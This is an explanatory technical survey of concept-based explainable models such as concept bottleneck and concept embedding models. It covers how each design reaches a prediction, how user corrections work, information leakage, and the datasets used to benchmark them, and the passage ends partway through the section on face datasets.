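# Benchmarking concept-based explainable models: accuracy, interpretability and computational cost across datasets

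## What is a concept-based model, and what is there to compare?

A concept-based model is a machine-learning model that predicts named properties of its input, which people can check, and then uses those predictions to reach its answer. For example, an ordinary image classifier takes a photograph of a bird and outputs a species, while a concept-based model first scores attributes such as "striped chest" or "curved beak" and computes the species from those scores. A birder who doubts the answer can look at the chest and see whether the model got that part right. Researchers have proposed the same approach for medicine, where a radiologist might want to check a reported bone spur before accepting a grade of arthritis. Benchmarking the many existing designs means running several on the same datasets and measuring how often each gets the label right, how reliable its concepts are, and how much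 computation it uses.

The named properties are called concepts, though researchers use the word in several ways. In *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023) sorted its uses into human-defined attributes, clusters of similar samples that a network finds by itself, representative training examples, and short text descriptions of a class. In benchmarks, a concept is usually a human-defined attribute that an annotator can mark as present or absent.

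Poeta and colleagues also separate models with concepts built in from post-hoc methods, which look for concepts in a network that has already been trained. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used linear probes (simple classifiers fitted to a network's internal activations) to read bird attributes from an ordinary trained classifier. The probes got about 9% of attributes wrong, compared with about 3% for models trained on the attributes from the start. Even an accurate probe offers no obvious way to change one attribute inside the network and see how the predicted species changes.

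### The two parts

The idea was already in use in 2009, when Kumar and colleagues used named attributes to recognise faces and Lampert and colleagues used them to identify animals. Neural networks trained straight from pixels to labels then became more accurate than both approaches. The modern version dates from 2020, when Koh and colleagues gave a simple way to convert almost any such network. They resize one layer to have one neuron per concept and add a training penalty that pushes each neuron to match its concept.

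Their bird task uses the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, known as CUB, with 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Each training example is a triple (x, c, y). The input x is the photograph, c is a list of k = 112 zeros and ones recording which attributes the bird has, and y is the species, the label. The model has two parts:

- the concept predictor g, which maps the photograph to k concept scores, ĉ = g(x);
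- the label predictor f, which maps those scores to a species, ŷ = f(ĉ).

The whole model is therefore ŷ = f(g(x)). It is called a concept bottleneck model (CBM) because f predicts the species from those 112 numbers alone. After training, the model doesn't need concept labels because g predicts them.

Only the second part is readable. On the bird task, g was a large pretrained image network (the backbone) with its final layer resized, and its workings were opaque. The label predictor f was a single linear layer, which gives each species a weighted sum of the concept scores, and anyone can inspect the weights. A linear layer is still by far the most common choice for f. Later designs represent each concept with a vector instead of a single score, or build a logical rule for each input.

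### Three ways to train it

Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes, and later work still uses all of them.

Independent training fits the two parts separately. The concept predictor learns from photographs and annotated attributes, and the label predictor f learns from the annotated attributes and species. The two are connected only at test time, when f receives predicted scores instead of the annotated attributes it was trained on.

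Sequential training fits g first, freezes it, and then fits f using g's predictions as input. This lets f adapt to g's systematic errors. For example, if g often misses a striped chest, f can learn to put less weight on the score for that concept.

Joint training fits both at once by minimising, summed over the training set,

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ_j L_C(g_j(x), c_j),

where L_Y penalises wrong species, L_C penalises a wrong score for concept j, and λ > 0 sets how much the concepts count. As λ goes to zero the concepts drop out and what remains is an ordinary classifier with a narrow layer. As λ grows very large the result approaches sequential training. There is no universal good value: Koh and colleagues settled on 0.01 for the birds and on 1 for a second task, grading arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical findings.

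Their 2020 results on the birds, with an ordinary network as the black-box baseline, were:

| Training scheme | What f learns from | Species wrong | Attributes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | annotated concepts | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | scores from a frozen g | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint (λ = 0.01) | scores from a g that is still changing | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Black-box baseline | no concepts | 17.5% | 9.3% (by probe) |

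Joint training closes most of the gap to the baseline, partly because the species penalty also trains g, adjusting the scores to improve the species prediction. This adjustment can also cause leakage, where a score carries information beyond the concept it is named for.

### Correcting a concept

An intervention replaces a predicted concept with a corrected value at test time and recomputes the label without retraining. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole et al., 2026) illustrates this with a small CBM that uses six attributes to distinguish two sparrow species, Le Conte's and Savannah. The concept predictor misses the striped chest, so the model outputs the wrong species. When the user switches "striped chest" on, f runs again on the edited list and outputs the right species.

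In the original bird models, the sequential and joint versions of f took raw scores with no fixed range as input, so a correction could not simply set a score to 1. Koh and colleagues instead set it to the 95th percentile of its training values if the attribute was present and to the 5th percentile if it was absent. They also corrected attributes in groups, on the reasonable assumption that a person asked about wing colour will name the colour rather than answer a series of yes-or-no questions.

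The main attraction is that concepts are often easier to judge than labels. Many people who cannot tell a Savannah sparrow from a Le Conte's sparrow can see whether a bird's chest is striped. Users can also intervene to test what-if questions, such as whether the model would still predict severe arthritis if the bone spur were absent. These tests describe only the model. Swelling may help a model predict arthritis without being a cause of it, so editing the "swelling" score does not show what treating the swelling would do.

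It is less clear whether people benefit in practice. In the sparrow study by Bogani and colleagues, participants working alone classified 73% of the birds correctly. Those who saw only the model's label reached 79%, and those who could also see and edit the concepts reached 83%. The difference between the last two groups became statistically significant only when the researchers excluded the 35% of participants who never edited anything, which raised the 83% to 86%. People who choose to edit may simply be more careful, though the same exclusion made no difference in a parallel study on phishing emails, where the concepts were vaguer and editing them did not improve accuracy. Most benchmarks don't test real users. They simulate them with a program that copies in the annotated value, which assumes a person who always answers and never makes mistakes.

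### Accuracy against interpretability

When networks that predict labels directly from pixels overtook the attribute models of 2009, many researchers concluded that using readable concepts reduces accuracy. This reasoning is sound if the list of concepts meets one condition.

A concept set is complete if its true values determine the label. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes this as I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, meaning that once the concepts C are known, the input X holds almost no further information about the label Y. If the set is incomplete, a label predictor given only true concept values can do no better than choose the most common label for each combination of values, so its accuracy cannot exceed the average of max_y P(y | C). For example, if three equally common sparrow species share every concept value in the set and differ only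 in something the set omits, such as tail shape, no label predictor can get more than a third of them right from those values.

The loss can be large. When Espinosa Zarlenga cut the bird task to 22 concepts, an independently trained CBM identified 47.6% of birds, while a model that added 500 unlabelled numbers to the same concepts identified 73.3%. Such extra numbers form a side-channel, which carries information from the input to the label predictor outside the named concepts.

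Correcting a model's concepts does not make up for concepts missing from its list. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, showed this with pictures of two types of fictional robot, labelled by a rule they wrote themselves. When the concepts were the ones in the rule, a fully corrected CBM reached 92% accuracy, against 88% for a black-box network. They then replaced the single concept for foot shape with the six foot subtypes that an annotator would have seen in the training sample. Four in ten test robots had feet of some other subtype, so every foot concept was correctly marked "absent" and the model had no information about whether the feet were pointed or flat. With every concept corrected, it classified 77% of those robots correctly and 92% of the rest, which left it about two points below the black box overall.

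So accuracy and interpretability do trade off when the concept set is incomplete, but this is not a general law. On the knee x-rays, where the concepts are much the same findings that radiologists use to assign the grade, the CBMs of 2020 matched or slightly beat the ordinary network. Even with a complete set, a CBM can lose accuracy because the concept predictor misreads the image or the label predictor is too simple for the rule. A textbook example of the second problem, given by Debot and Marra (2025) in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, is the label "exactly one of these two concepts is present", which no linear layer can compute from the two concepts alone.

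Concept sets are usually incomplete, since nobody knows in advance every property that will matter and each one costs money to annotate. Every remedy has a drawback. A longer list takes more work to annotate and read, and a more flexible label predictor is harder to follow. A side-channel restores accuracy, but the concepts no longer account for the whole prediction. Debot and Marra count any reliance on a side-channel as lost interpretability, which they would measure and penalise in training. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete set the strict CBM also offers only a partial explanation and is far less accurate, so there is little reason to prefer it. This is a strong argument provided that the model with the side-channel still uses its concepts where it can, but we cannot tell whether it does from accuracy alone.

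### What a benchmark has to weigh

A comparison of concept-based models therefore reports several quantities. Task accuracy is the share of photographs given the right species. Concept accuracy is the share of photograph-attribute pairs given the right answer. Reliance on concepts is harder to measure; Debot and Marra propose feeding the side-channel a value unrelated to the photograph and counting how often the predicted species stays the same. The response to corrections is the change in task accuracy as true concept values replace predicted ones. The resources needed include computing, the time people spend checking concepts, and above all annotation work, which grows in proportion to the number of concepts.

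These quantities come apart, often enough that none can stand in for the rest. The most accurate network in the 2020 bird comparison, at 16.2% error, was one that learned to predict attributes as a side task. Its concept outputs fed into nothing, so editing them could not change the species. Among the CBMs, the joint model had the lowest error on both species and attributes, and it was the one that corrections failed to improve. (Letting f read probabilities instead of raw scores repaired this, and raised the species error from 19.9% to 22.4%.)

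Concept accuracy is also an unreliable summary of a model. The two 22-concept models that Espinosa Zarlenga compared differ by more than 25 points in task accuracy but predict concepts almost equally well. The AUC of their concept predictions, which is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, was 93.9% for the strict CBM and 93.7% for the model with the side-channel.

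Which model ranks higher can also depend on how it is used. Skirzyński and colleagues forced a CBM to ignore one robot part, the knees, which its concept predictor could detect no better than chance. This raised accuracy before any correction. But the knees were also the concept that most often needed correcting, and the altered model gained only 1 to 2 points from a full set of corrections, while the original gained about 8 and ended up more accurate. The altered model is therefore the better choice for someone who plans to run it unattended, and the original is better for someone who will correct it, so an average of the two scores would not help either person choose.

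Research on CBMs has grown quickly. In *What's in the Bottle?* (May 2026), Knab, Steinmann and colleagues surveyed more than 100 works on these models. Their count rises from 2 papers in 2020 to 11 in 2023, 33 in 2024 and 50 in 2025, and over 80% of the papers use only images. They found no standard metric that covers prediction, interpretability and intervention together, and no benchmark suite designed for CBMs that tests the quality and use of concepts across different kinds of data. Many papers also report accuracy without accounting for the number of concepts used, which favours models with more concepts.

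## How do bottleneck, embedding and reasoning models reach a prediction?

Concept-based models differ in the input their label predictor receives, and therefore in how much information from the image can affect the label without going through a named concept.

A toy case shows the difference. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, describe fruit by three concepts, "soft", "round" and "yellow", and ask whether a given fruit is a banana. Suppose a photograph shows a soft banana in deep shade, and the concept predictor outputs 0.8 for soft, 0.1 for round and 0.3 for yellow. The last score is wrong, and a user corrects it to 1. (These scores, like the weights and vectors below, are illustrative.)

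### One score per concept: the CBM

A CBM hands over three numbers and nothing else. Let the label predictor be linear,

s = −2 + 0 × soft − 4 × round + 4 × yellow,

and let the sigmoid function σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) turn s into a probability of "banana". Softness gets no weight because bananas can be soft or hard.

In a soft CBM, the label predictor uses the concept probabilities directly. Here s = −2 − 0.4 + 1.2 = −1.2, which gives a banana probability of 0.23. After the correction, s = −2 − 0.4 + 4 = 1.6, and the probability rises to 0.83.

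In a hard CBM, the label predictor accepts only zeros and ones, and there are two ways to produce them. The simpler one rounds each probability, so that 0.5 or more becomes 1. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, call the result a Boolean CBM. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead treat each probability as a chance. Their model averages the label prediction over every combination of concept values, weighted by how likely the combination is:

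p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | c) p(c | x).

With many concepts there are too many combinations to list, so the model draws a sample of them. In the banana example the three versions give:

| What the label predictor reads | Banana, before correction | Banana, after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Rounded values | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Zeros and ones, averaged over combinations | 0.32 | 0.80 |

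The scores and weights are the same in every row. Two papers that both report a "hard CBM" may therefore have tested different models.

The word "soft" is ambiguous. Havasi and colleagues use it for models that pass on probabilities, but others also use it for models that pass on logits, the raw scores before the sigmoid, as the original bird models did. A probability of 0.99 corresponds to a logit of 4.6, and a probability of 0.9999 to a logit of 9.2. Anyone reading the displayed probabilities would take both to mean "certainly yellow", yet the second contributes twice as much to a linear label predictor's output. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the underlying structure, in which each concept has its own latent variable, the displayed probability is a sigmoid of that variable, and corrections also act through it. The training penalty pushes the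 variable to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from also encoding other information.

Concept scores can leak information about the label that the concepts themselves do not contain. Havasi and colleagues give the example of an animal classifier whose only concepts are "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concept values cannot distinguish them. But a concept predictor trained jointly with the label predictor can learn to score fur slightly above tail for cats and tail slightly above fur for dogs. Both concepts still look correct, and the label predictor can tell the animals apart by comparing the two scores. When a user sets "fur" to 1, this information is lost and the prediction can get worse. Sequential training also allows leakage, because the label predictor still learns from predicted scores. A hard CBM with independently trained parts does not, because its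 label predictor learns only from annotated zeros and ones.

This makes the hard version less accurate when the concept set is incomplete. It also loses information when concepts depend on one another. If an animal has either fur or scales and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, independent draws produce both a quarter of the time and neither a quarter of the time. A soft label predictor can learn during training what the pair (0.5, 0.5) usually means.

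In both soft and hard CBMs, once a user has corrected every concept, the predicted label is a fixed function of the concept values and no longer depends on the photograph. Most later designs lack this property.

### Two vectors per concept: the CEM

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed the concept embedding model, or CEM, for incomplete concept sets. It gives each concept a vector (an "embedding") in place of a single number, and works in four steps:

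1. For each concept i, two small layers turn the backbone's features into two vectors of length m: v_i⁺, which stands for "present", and v_i⁻, which stands for "absent".
2. A scoring function reads both vectors and outputs the probability p_i that the concept is present. All concepts share this function, and training pushes p_i towards the annotation.
3. The model mixes the two vectors in proportion to that probability: v_i = p_i v_i⁺ + (1 − p_i) v_i⁻.
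4. The label predictor, usually a linear layer, reads the mixed vectors of all k concepts laid end to end, which makes k × m numbers.

Take m = 2, and suppose that the shaded photograph gives "yellow" the vectors v⁺ = (2.0, 0.5) and v⁻ = (0.0, 1.5). With p = 0.3 the mixture is

0.3 × (2.0, 0.5) + 0.7 × (0.0, 1.5) = (0.6, 1.2).

When the user corrects "yellow", p becomes 1 and the mixture becomes (2.0, 0.5), the pure "present" vector. The mixtures for "soft" and "round" do not change. The label predictor receives six numbers, while the CBM's received three. With m = 16, it would receive 1,792 numbers for the 112 attributes of the bird task.

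A correction in a CEM replaces the mixing weight and leaves both vectors unchanged. The backbone computed v⁺ from this photograph, so it can differ from the v⁺ of another yellow fruit, and the label predictor can use the difference. Even with all three concepts corrected, two fruits that are both soft, long and yellow can receive different labels, so the displayed concepts do not determine the label. Keeping the vectors is useful when the concept list leaves something out, because a correction no longer erases all the other information in a concept's representation.

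The user sees the probabilities p_i, but these affect the label predictor only by setting how v⁺ and v⁻ are mixed. If training left v⁺ and v⁻ nearly equal for some concept, the displayed probability could still be confident and correct, but changing it would have almost no effect on the predicted label. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reduce this risk with a training method called RandInt. In each training step, it replaces p_i with the annotated value for a random share of concepts, so that the label predictor also trains on v⁺ or v⁻ alone. For those concepts, the label error updates only the vector that matches the annotation.

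Barbiero and colleagues object that the label predictor's weights lose their meaning in a CEM. In a CBM, a weight of 4 on "yellow" means that yellowness raises the score for "banana". A CEM's weights instead apply to individual entries of a vector such as [2.3, 0.3, −3.5, …]. These entries have no names, so the layer is much harder to interpret even though it is still linear.

### A rule for each image: the DCR

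The deep concept reasoner (DCR) keeps the vectors but uses them only to write a logical rule, which it then evaluates on the concept scores, called truth degrees. In the DCR experiments with annotated concepts, a trained CEM supplied both the vectors and the scores, so the DCR in effect replaced the CEM's label predictor.

A rule joins concepts, some of them negated, with "and". For the banana, it might be "yellow and not round". For each class, one small network takes a concept's vector and outputs a sign φ, near 1 if the concept should appear as it is and near 0 if it should be negated. A second network outputs a relevance ψ, near 1 if the concept belongs in the rule and near 0 if it should be left out.

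The evaluation uses fuzzy logic, which lets a statement be true to any degree between 0 and 1. In the version Barbiero and colleagues chose, "not a" is 1 − a, "a and b" is the smaller of the two values, and "a or b" is the larger. Write ĉ_i for the score of concept i. The model computes

- the signed value ℓ_i = min{max(1 − φ_i, ĉ_i), max(1 − ĉ_i, φ_i)}, which equals ĉ_i when φ_i = 1 and 1 − ĉ_i when φ_i = 0;
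- the filtered value max(1 − ψ_i, ℓ_i), which equals ℓ_i when ψ_i = 1 and 1 when ψ_i = 0;
- the class score ŷ, the smallest filtered value.

A dropped concept gets the value 1 because a 1 can never be the smallest number in the list unless all the others are 1 too. For the shaded banana:

| Concept | Score ĉ | Sign φ | Relevance ψ | Signed value | Filtered value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| soft | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
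| round | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| yellow | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The banana score is the smallest value among the rule's conditions, here 0.3 for "yellow". Correcting "yellow" to 1, without changing the rule, raises the score to 0.9, because "not round" now has the smallest value. The other concepts have no effect unless one of them becomes the smallest. In the CBM, changing any score with a nonzero weight changes the answer a little.

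The relevance network keeps rules short by scoring concepts relative to each other. It gives each concept a raw score, subtracts the average score of all concepts, and applies a sigmoid. If the raw scores are −3 for soft and 2 for both round and yellow, the average is 1/3 and the relevances are about 0.03, 0.84 and 0.84. Users can adjust a single parameter to favour longer or shorter rules.

Because a DCR builds a separate rule for each image, it can handle the label "exactly one of these two concepts is present", which a linear layer cannot. Barbiero and colleagues found that the DCR built "first and not second" for some inputs and "second and not first" for others, which together define the label correctly. Joining the rules from many inputs with "or" gives a summary for the whole class. On a task of adding two handwritten digits, the summary for the total 17 was "a 9 and then an 8, or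 an 8 and then a 9". Barbiero and colleagues caution that such summaries only approximate what the model does, and that rules can become long when telling two classes apart requires many concepts.

Anyone can check a DCR's rule by hand against the concept scores, but it is harder to explain why the model produced that rule. The two networks take the vectors as input, and the vectors hold more information about the image than the scores do. With three concepts, the networks can produce 27 combinations of "as it is", "negated" and "left out" for each class. Two fruits with identical concept scores can get different rules and so different labels. Barbiero and colleagues consider this a strength, and they attribute the DCR's advantage over simpler readable models on their harder tasks to the extra information in the vectors. In a comparison, a DCR therefore has a source of information that a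 CBM lacks.

The vectors can also affect the result more directly, because signs and relevances need not be exactly 0 or 1. If the relevance of "yellow" is 0.6 and the fruit is certainly not yellow, the filtered value is max(0.4, 0) = 0.4. A banana score of 0.4 would then come from the relevance network and not from any concept. If a CEM supplies the vectors, correcting a concept changes its mixed vector as well as its score, so the rule may also change.

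### Uncertain and dependent concepts

In the standard CBM and the CEM, correcting one concept does not change the predictions for the others. For example, telling the model that a bird is mainly yellow does not raise the predicted probability of a yellow crown, though a user would reasonably expect it to. Several designs update related concepts after a correction, and one also measures how unsure the model is about each concept.

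*Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023) introduces the probabilistic CBM, or ProbCBM, because images often leave it unclear whether a concept is present. ProbCBM represents each concept by a normal distribution over vectors, whereas a CEM computes a single vector. A wider distribution means more uncertainty, usually measured by multiplying the variances along the vector's dimensions. The model derives its uncertainty about the class from its uncertainty about the concepts, so Kim and colleagues note that a user can trace an uncertain label back to an uncertain concept. The label still depends on vectors, as in a CEM. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, note that ProbCBM's distributions have no covariance terms and so cannot represent links between concepts. They expect corrections to work about as well as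 in a CEM. In a handful of randomly chosen test images, *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) found that ProbCBM often reported low uncertainty for concepts that were visibly unclear.

The autoregressive CBM, or ACBM, of Havasi and colleagues predicts concepts one after another. Each prediction uses the image and all the concepts already predicted:

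p(c | x) = p(c_1 | x) × p(c_2 | x, c_1) × … × p(c_k | x, c_1, …, c_{k−1}).

Once the model has sampled "fur", it can give "scales" a probability near zero, so it is unlikely to predict an animal with both. The label predictor takes only the sampled zeros and ones as input. Because the model samples concepts in sequence, correcting a later concept cannot directly change an earlier one, so corrections need a modified sampling procedure.

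Vandenhirtz and colleagues remove the ordering. Their stochastic CBM, or SCBM, predicts a joint normal distribution over the logits of all the concepts, with a mean μ for each and a covariance matrix Σ that records which ones rise and fall together. When a user corrects a set S of concepts, the textbook formula for a conditional normal distribution updates the means of the rest:

new μ_rest = μ_rest + Σ_rest,S (Σ_S,S)⁻¹ (η′_S − μ_S),

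where η′_S holds the corrected logits. Suppose "mainly yellow" has a mean logit of −1 and "yellow crown" one of −0.5, each with variance 1 and with a covariance of 0.8. If the user's correction moves the first logit to 1, a shift of 2, the second moves to −0.5 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.1. At these means, the probability of a yellow crown goes from 38% to 75% without anyone touching it.

The size of the shift in a corrected logit now matters because it affects every related concept. The older rule sets the logit to its 95th percentile in the training data. If the model had already predicted a higher value, confirming the concept would lower its logit and push related concepts in the wrong direction. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead search for the logit that best fits the correction within a statistical confidence region, and allow it to move only in the direction of the correction. The covariance matrix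 can vary from image to image or stay fixed for the whole dataset. A fixed matrix gives users a single set of links between concepts to inspect, but it assumes that those links are the same in every image.

The SCBM's label predictor takes sampled zeros and ones as input to prevent leakage. This reduces leakage but doesn't quite eliminate it, because the parts are trained jointly. Suppose the concept predictor learned to assign cats a probability of 0.9 for fur and 0.6 for tail, and dogs the reverse. Independent draws would then produce "fur but no tail" for 36% of samples from a cat and 6% from a dog, so the average prediction over many draws would still favour the right animal.

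The energy-based CBM, or ECBM, has no separate label predictor. Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, train three networks that each output an "energy", a number that is low when two things fit together. One scores the image against a label, one the image against the concepts, and one the concepts against a label. To make a prediction, the model searches for the concepts c and label y that minimise the weighted sum

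E_class(x, y) + λ_c E_concept(x, c) + λ_g E_global(c, y).

The search represents the concepts and the label as numbers between 0 and 1, improves them step by step with the networks frozen, and then rounds them. To apply a correction, the model fixes one concept at its true value and predicts the other concepts and the label given that value. The same networks can estimate conditional probabilities, such as how likely a Kentucky warbler with a black bill is to have a black crown.

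The first term of this sum connects the image directly to the label, so an ECBM has a side-channel even though its diagram shows no separate branch for one. Because the search adjusts the concepts and the label together, evidence for a label can also change the reported concepts. An ECBM that predicts the species from the image can fill in concepts that usually go with that species, including ones the image does not show. High concept accuracy is then partly a result of the label prediction, whereas a CBM predicts the label from the concepts.

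*ReCBM* (2026) uses the model's uncertainty about each concept to control which concepts may influence others and which receive corrections from them. *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) learns a network of links between concepts and passes each change in a concept to its neighbours before computing the label.

### Models with a concept graph

A standard CBM connects every concept directly to the label. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) object that such a model of lung cancer would treat a cough, a symptom, the same way as smoking, a cause. Their model and several others arrange concepts and labels in a graph, where each variable depends only on its parents. Smoking might lead to bronchitis, and bronchitis to shortness of breath.

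Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Concept Graph Models*, treat the label as one more variable alongside the concepts. Their causal concept graph model (CGM) computes one latent factor per variable from the image and uses each factor to produce a preliminary copy of its variable. It then predicts each variable's final value from its parents' copies and its own latent factor. Using copies prevents circular computation when two variables could each help predict the other. The graph can come from an expert or be learned by the model. Either way, it describes how the model reasons, which need not match real-world causes. Dominici and colleagues point out that a model might predict heart attacks well by inferring smoking from lung cancer and heart attacks from smoking, although smoking causes the cancer.

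De Felice and colleagues want the graph to match real causes. Their causally reliable CBM, written C²BM, accepts a graph from an expert or builds one in two stages: a search algorithm finds the links that the data support, and a language model with access to relevant documents settles those whose direction the data leave open. The graph may not contain loops. Each variable that has parents is then a weighted sum of them,

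V_i = Σ_j θ_ij V_j, summed over the parents j of i,

but the weights θ_ij are not fixed. A separate network sets them afresh for every image. In the banana example, the label could equal 2 × yellow − 1 × round for one photograph and 0.5 × yellow + 1 × round for the next. Each equation is easy to read, but it holds for one image only, much like a DCR's rule. De Felice and colleagues prove that the model can approximate any function whatever the graph. This guarantees flexibility, and it also means that drawing a sparse graph does not by itself limit what the model can predict from the image.

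CREAM (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*) enforces its graph more strictly. The designer fills in two tables of zeros and ones, showing which concepts may influence which others and which classes, and the model removes every connection marked zero. For a dataset of clothing images, "clothes" may influence "tops", and "tops" may influence "T-shirt", "pullover" and "shirt", so the T-shirt score depends on a single concept. CREAM also handles concepts that exclude each other, such as the possible colours of a tail, by making their probabilities add up to 1.

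Kalampalikis and colleagues compare the other designs in the first table. In a standard CBM, no concept influences another. In an ACBM, each concept influences all the later ones. In an SCBM, any influence between concepts goes both ways, while in a C²BM it goes one way along selected links.

Parent concepts in CREAM act on their children through latent features, not through the displayed scores, so correcting "clothes" does not change "tops" by default. It does not change the label either, because "clothes" has no direct link to any class. Kalampalikis and colleagues describe a way to pass the correction on by working backwards from the corrected score to the features that would have produced it, but this requires soft scores and a one-to-one match between features and concepts. The hierarchical reasoning model in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph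 Learning* (2025) passes corrections on more directly. It stores learned rules and uses a concept's parents to select the rule that predicts it, so correcting a parent can switch the rule for the child. People can also edit the rules or forbid particular links during training.

### Paths around the concepts

The designs can look alike in a diagram and still differ in whether the image can affect the label once a user has corrected every concept:

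| Design | What the label depends on | What still varies with the image after a full correction |
|---|---|---|
| CBM, soft or hard | one score, or one 0 or 1, per concept | nothing |
| ACBM, SCBM | sampled zeros and ones | nothing |
| CEM | one mixed vector per concept | the contents of the vectors |
| DCR | concept scores, combined by a rule | the rule |
| ECBM | the concepts and the image | the image's fit with each label |
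| CGM | parent concepts and a latent factor | the latent factor |
| C²BM | a weighted sum of parent concepts | the weights |
| CREAM | parent concepts, plus an optional number per class | the optional number |

Some designers openly add such a path, called a side-channel. The simplest version is a hybrid CBM, which has extra unlabelled numbers beside its concept scores. Koh and colleagues warned in 2020 that a side-channel may carry its own version of a listed concept. In the banana example, an extra number might have come to encode dark fruit. Setting "yellow" to 1 would not change that number, so it would still lower the score for "banana", and the concepts would not show why the correction had failed.

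Later designs handle this in different ways. Havasi and colleagues restrict the side-channel to a few extra zeros and ones, and train a small network to guess them from the named concepts. To get a prediction based on the named concepts alone, a user can replace the extra values with these guesses. CREAM gives each class one extra number and switches the whole side-channel off at random during training, which pushes the model to rely on concepts where it can. Correcting a concept leaves CREAM's extra numbers unchanged, but *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) extends the SCBM's covariance matrix to cover the extra variables, so correcting "yellow" would also adjust an extra variable that tends to vary with it.

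These differences affect what a benchmark score means. A strict CBM that beats a label predictor trained and tested on the true concepts must be leaking, whereas a model with a side-channel can do so legitimately. Comparing a graph model that has a side-channel with a standard CBM also mixes the effect of the graph with that of the side-channel. Kalampalikis and colleagues ran both CREAM and a standard CBM with and without a side-channel, which lets the two effects be separated.

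## Which datasets are used, and what can each one show?

A side-channel helps most when the concepts leave something out, so two designs can look equal on one dataset and far apart on another. Much of what researchers know about these designs comes from a single dataset. Skirzyński and colleagues counted the datasets in 123 papers published since 2020 and found CUB, the bird photographs, in 72 of them. Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) appears in 22, the celebrity portraits of CelebA in 21, and the skin disease photographs of SkinCon in 15. They also recorded known problems with each dataset's concepts:

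| Dataset | Papers | Inputs | Concepts | Usual task | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 72 | 11,788 | 312 | bird species | noisy, missing, subjective, no clear use |
| AwA2 | 22 | 37,322 | 85 | animal species | noisy, missing, no clear use |
| CelebA | 21 | 202,599 | 40 | facial attributes | noisy, subjective, no clear use |
| SkinCon | 15 | 3,230 | 48 | type of skin lesion | noisy, subjective |
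| Derm7pt | 10 | 2,022 | 7 | melanoma or not | subjective |
| CheXpert | 7 | 224,316 | 14 | chest abnormalities | noisy, missing, subjective |
| OAI | 6 | 36,369 | 10 | severity of knee arthritis | missing; noise could not be checked |
| CEBaB | 4 | 15,089 | 4 | restaurant rating | noisy, missing, subjective, no clear use |

"No clear use" means that correcting a concept would serve no obvious practical purpose. For example, one task researchers have built from CelebA is deciding whether a celebrity is attractive, which few people need help with.

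Skirzyński and colleagues add that nobody designed these datasets for training models on concepts. That is a fair description of the three most popular ones, but slightly too broad for SkinCon, whose creators listed concept bottlenecks among its intended uses.

### Birds and animals

Almost nobody uses CUB's original attribute labels. Each photograph's labels for 312 attributes came from a single crowdworker, who was not a birder, and they are inconsistent. Some workers called a belly red where others called the same species' belly rufous, a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues cleaned the data in two steps that most later papers copied. They took a majority vote within each species, so that if more than half of the crows are labelled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. Then they dropped every attribute that fewer than ten species had after the vote. This left 112 attributes,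 which Kalampalikis and colleagues sort into 27 groups of mutually exclusive options, such as the possible colours of a tail.

The vote removes many careless answers, but it also removes real differences between birds of one species. Koh and colleagues acknowledge exceptions where males differ from females, young birds differ from adults, or something hides part of the bird. These exceptions are common. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the species-wide labels match the photograph's original annotation for only about 82% of image-attribute pairs.

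Class-level labels also change what a good result on CUB means. Kalampalikis and colleagues trained a linear label predictor on the true attributes, and it identified the species of every test bird. By this test the concept set is complete, because each species has its own fixed list of 112 attribute values. The result doesn't show whether the attributes visible in a given photograph are enough to identify the bird. Because the values are fixed for each species, a network that recognises the species by any means can also predict all 112 attributes correctly without detecting them in the photograph.

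Simulated corrections have a related problem. The "true" value that the program copies in comes from the species' list, so each correction gives the model some information about the correct species. Koh and colleagues limited this by setting an attribute to 0 when the relevant part was marked in the dataset as not visible to the annotator.

CUB is a good test of whether a model can learn fine distinctions from little data. Its standard split has 5,994 training photographs, according to *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), or about 30 for each of 200 species.

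AwA2 has 50 kinds of animal and about 750 photographs of each. It was built for zero-shot learning, in which a model must use a description to recognise a kind of animal it has never seen, so the 85 attributes describe each kind of animal, not individual photographs. Every photograph of a zebra has the label "stripes", even if a bush hides them. AwA2 has more images and fewer classes than CUB, but the same kind of concept labels.

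### Faces

Each CelebA image has its own annotations for 40 attributes, such as "smiling" or "narrow eyes". The dataset has no natural label to predict from these attributes, so researchers make up their own, and their choices differ.

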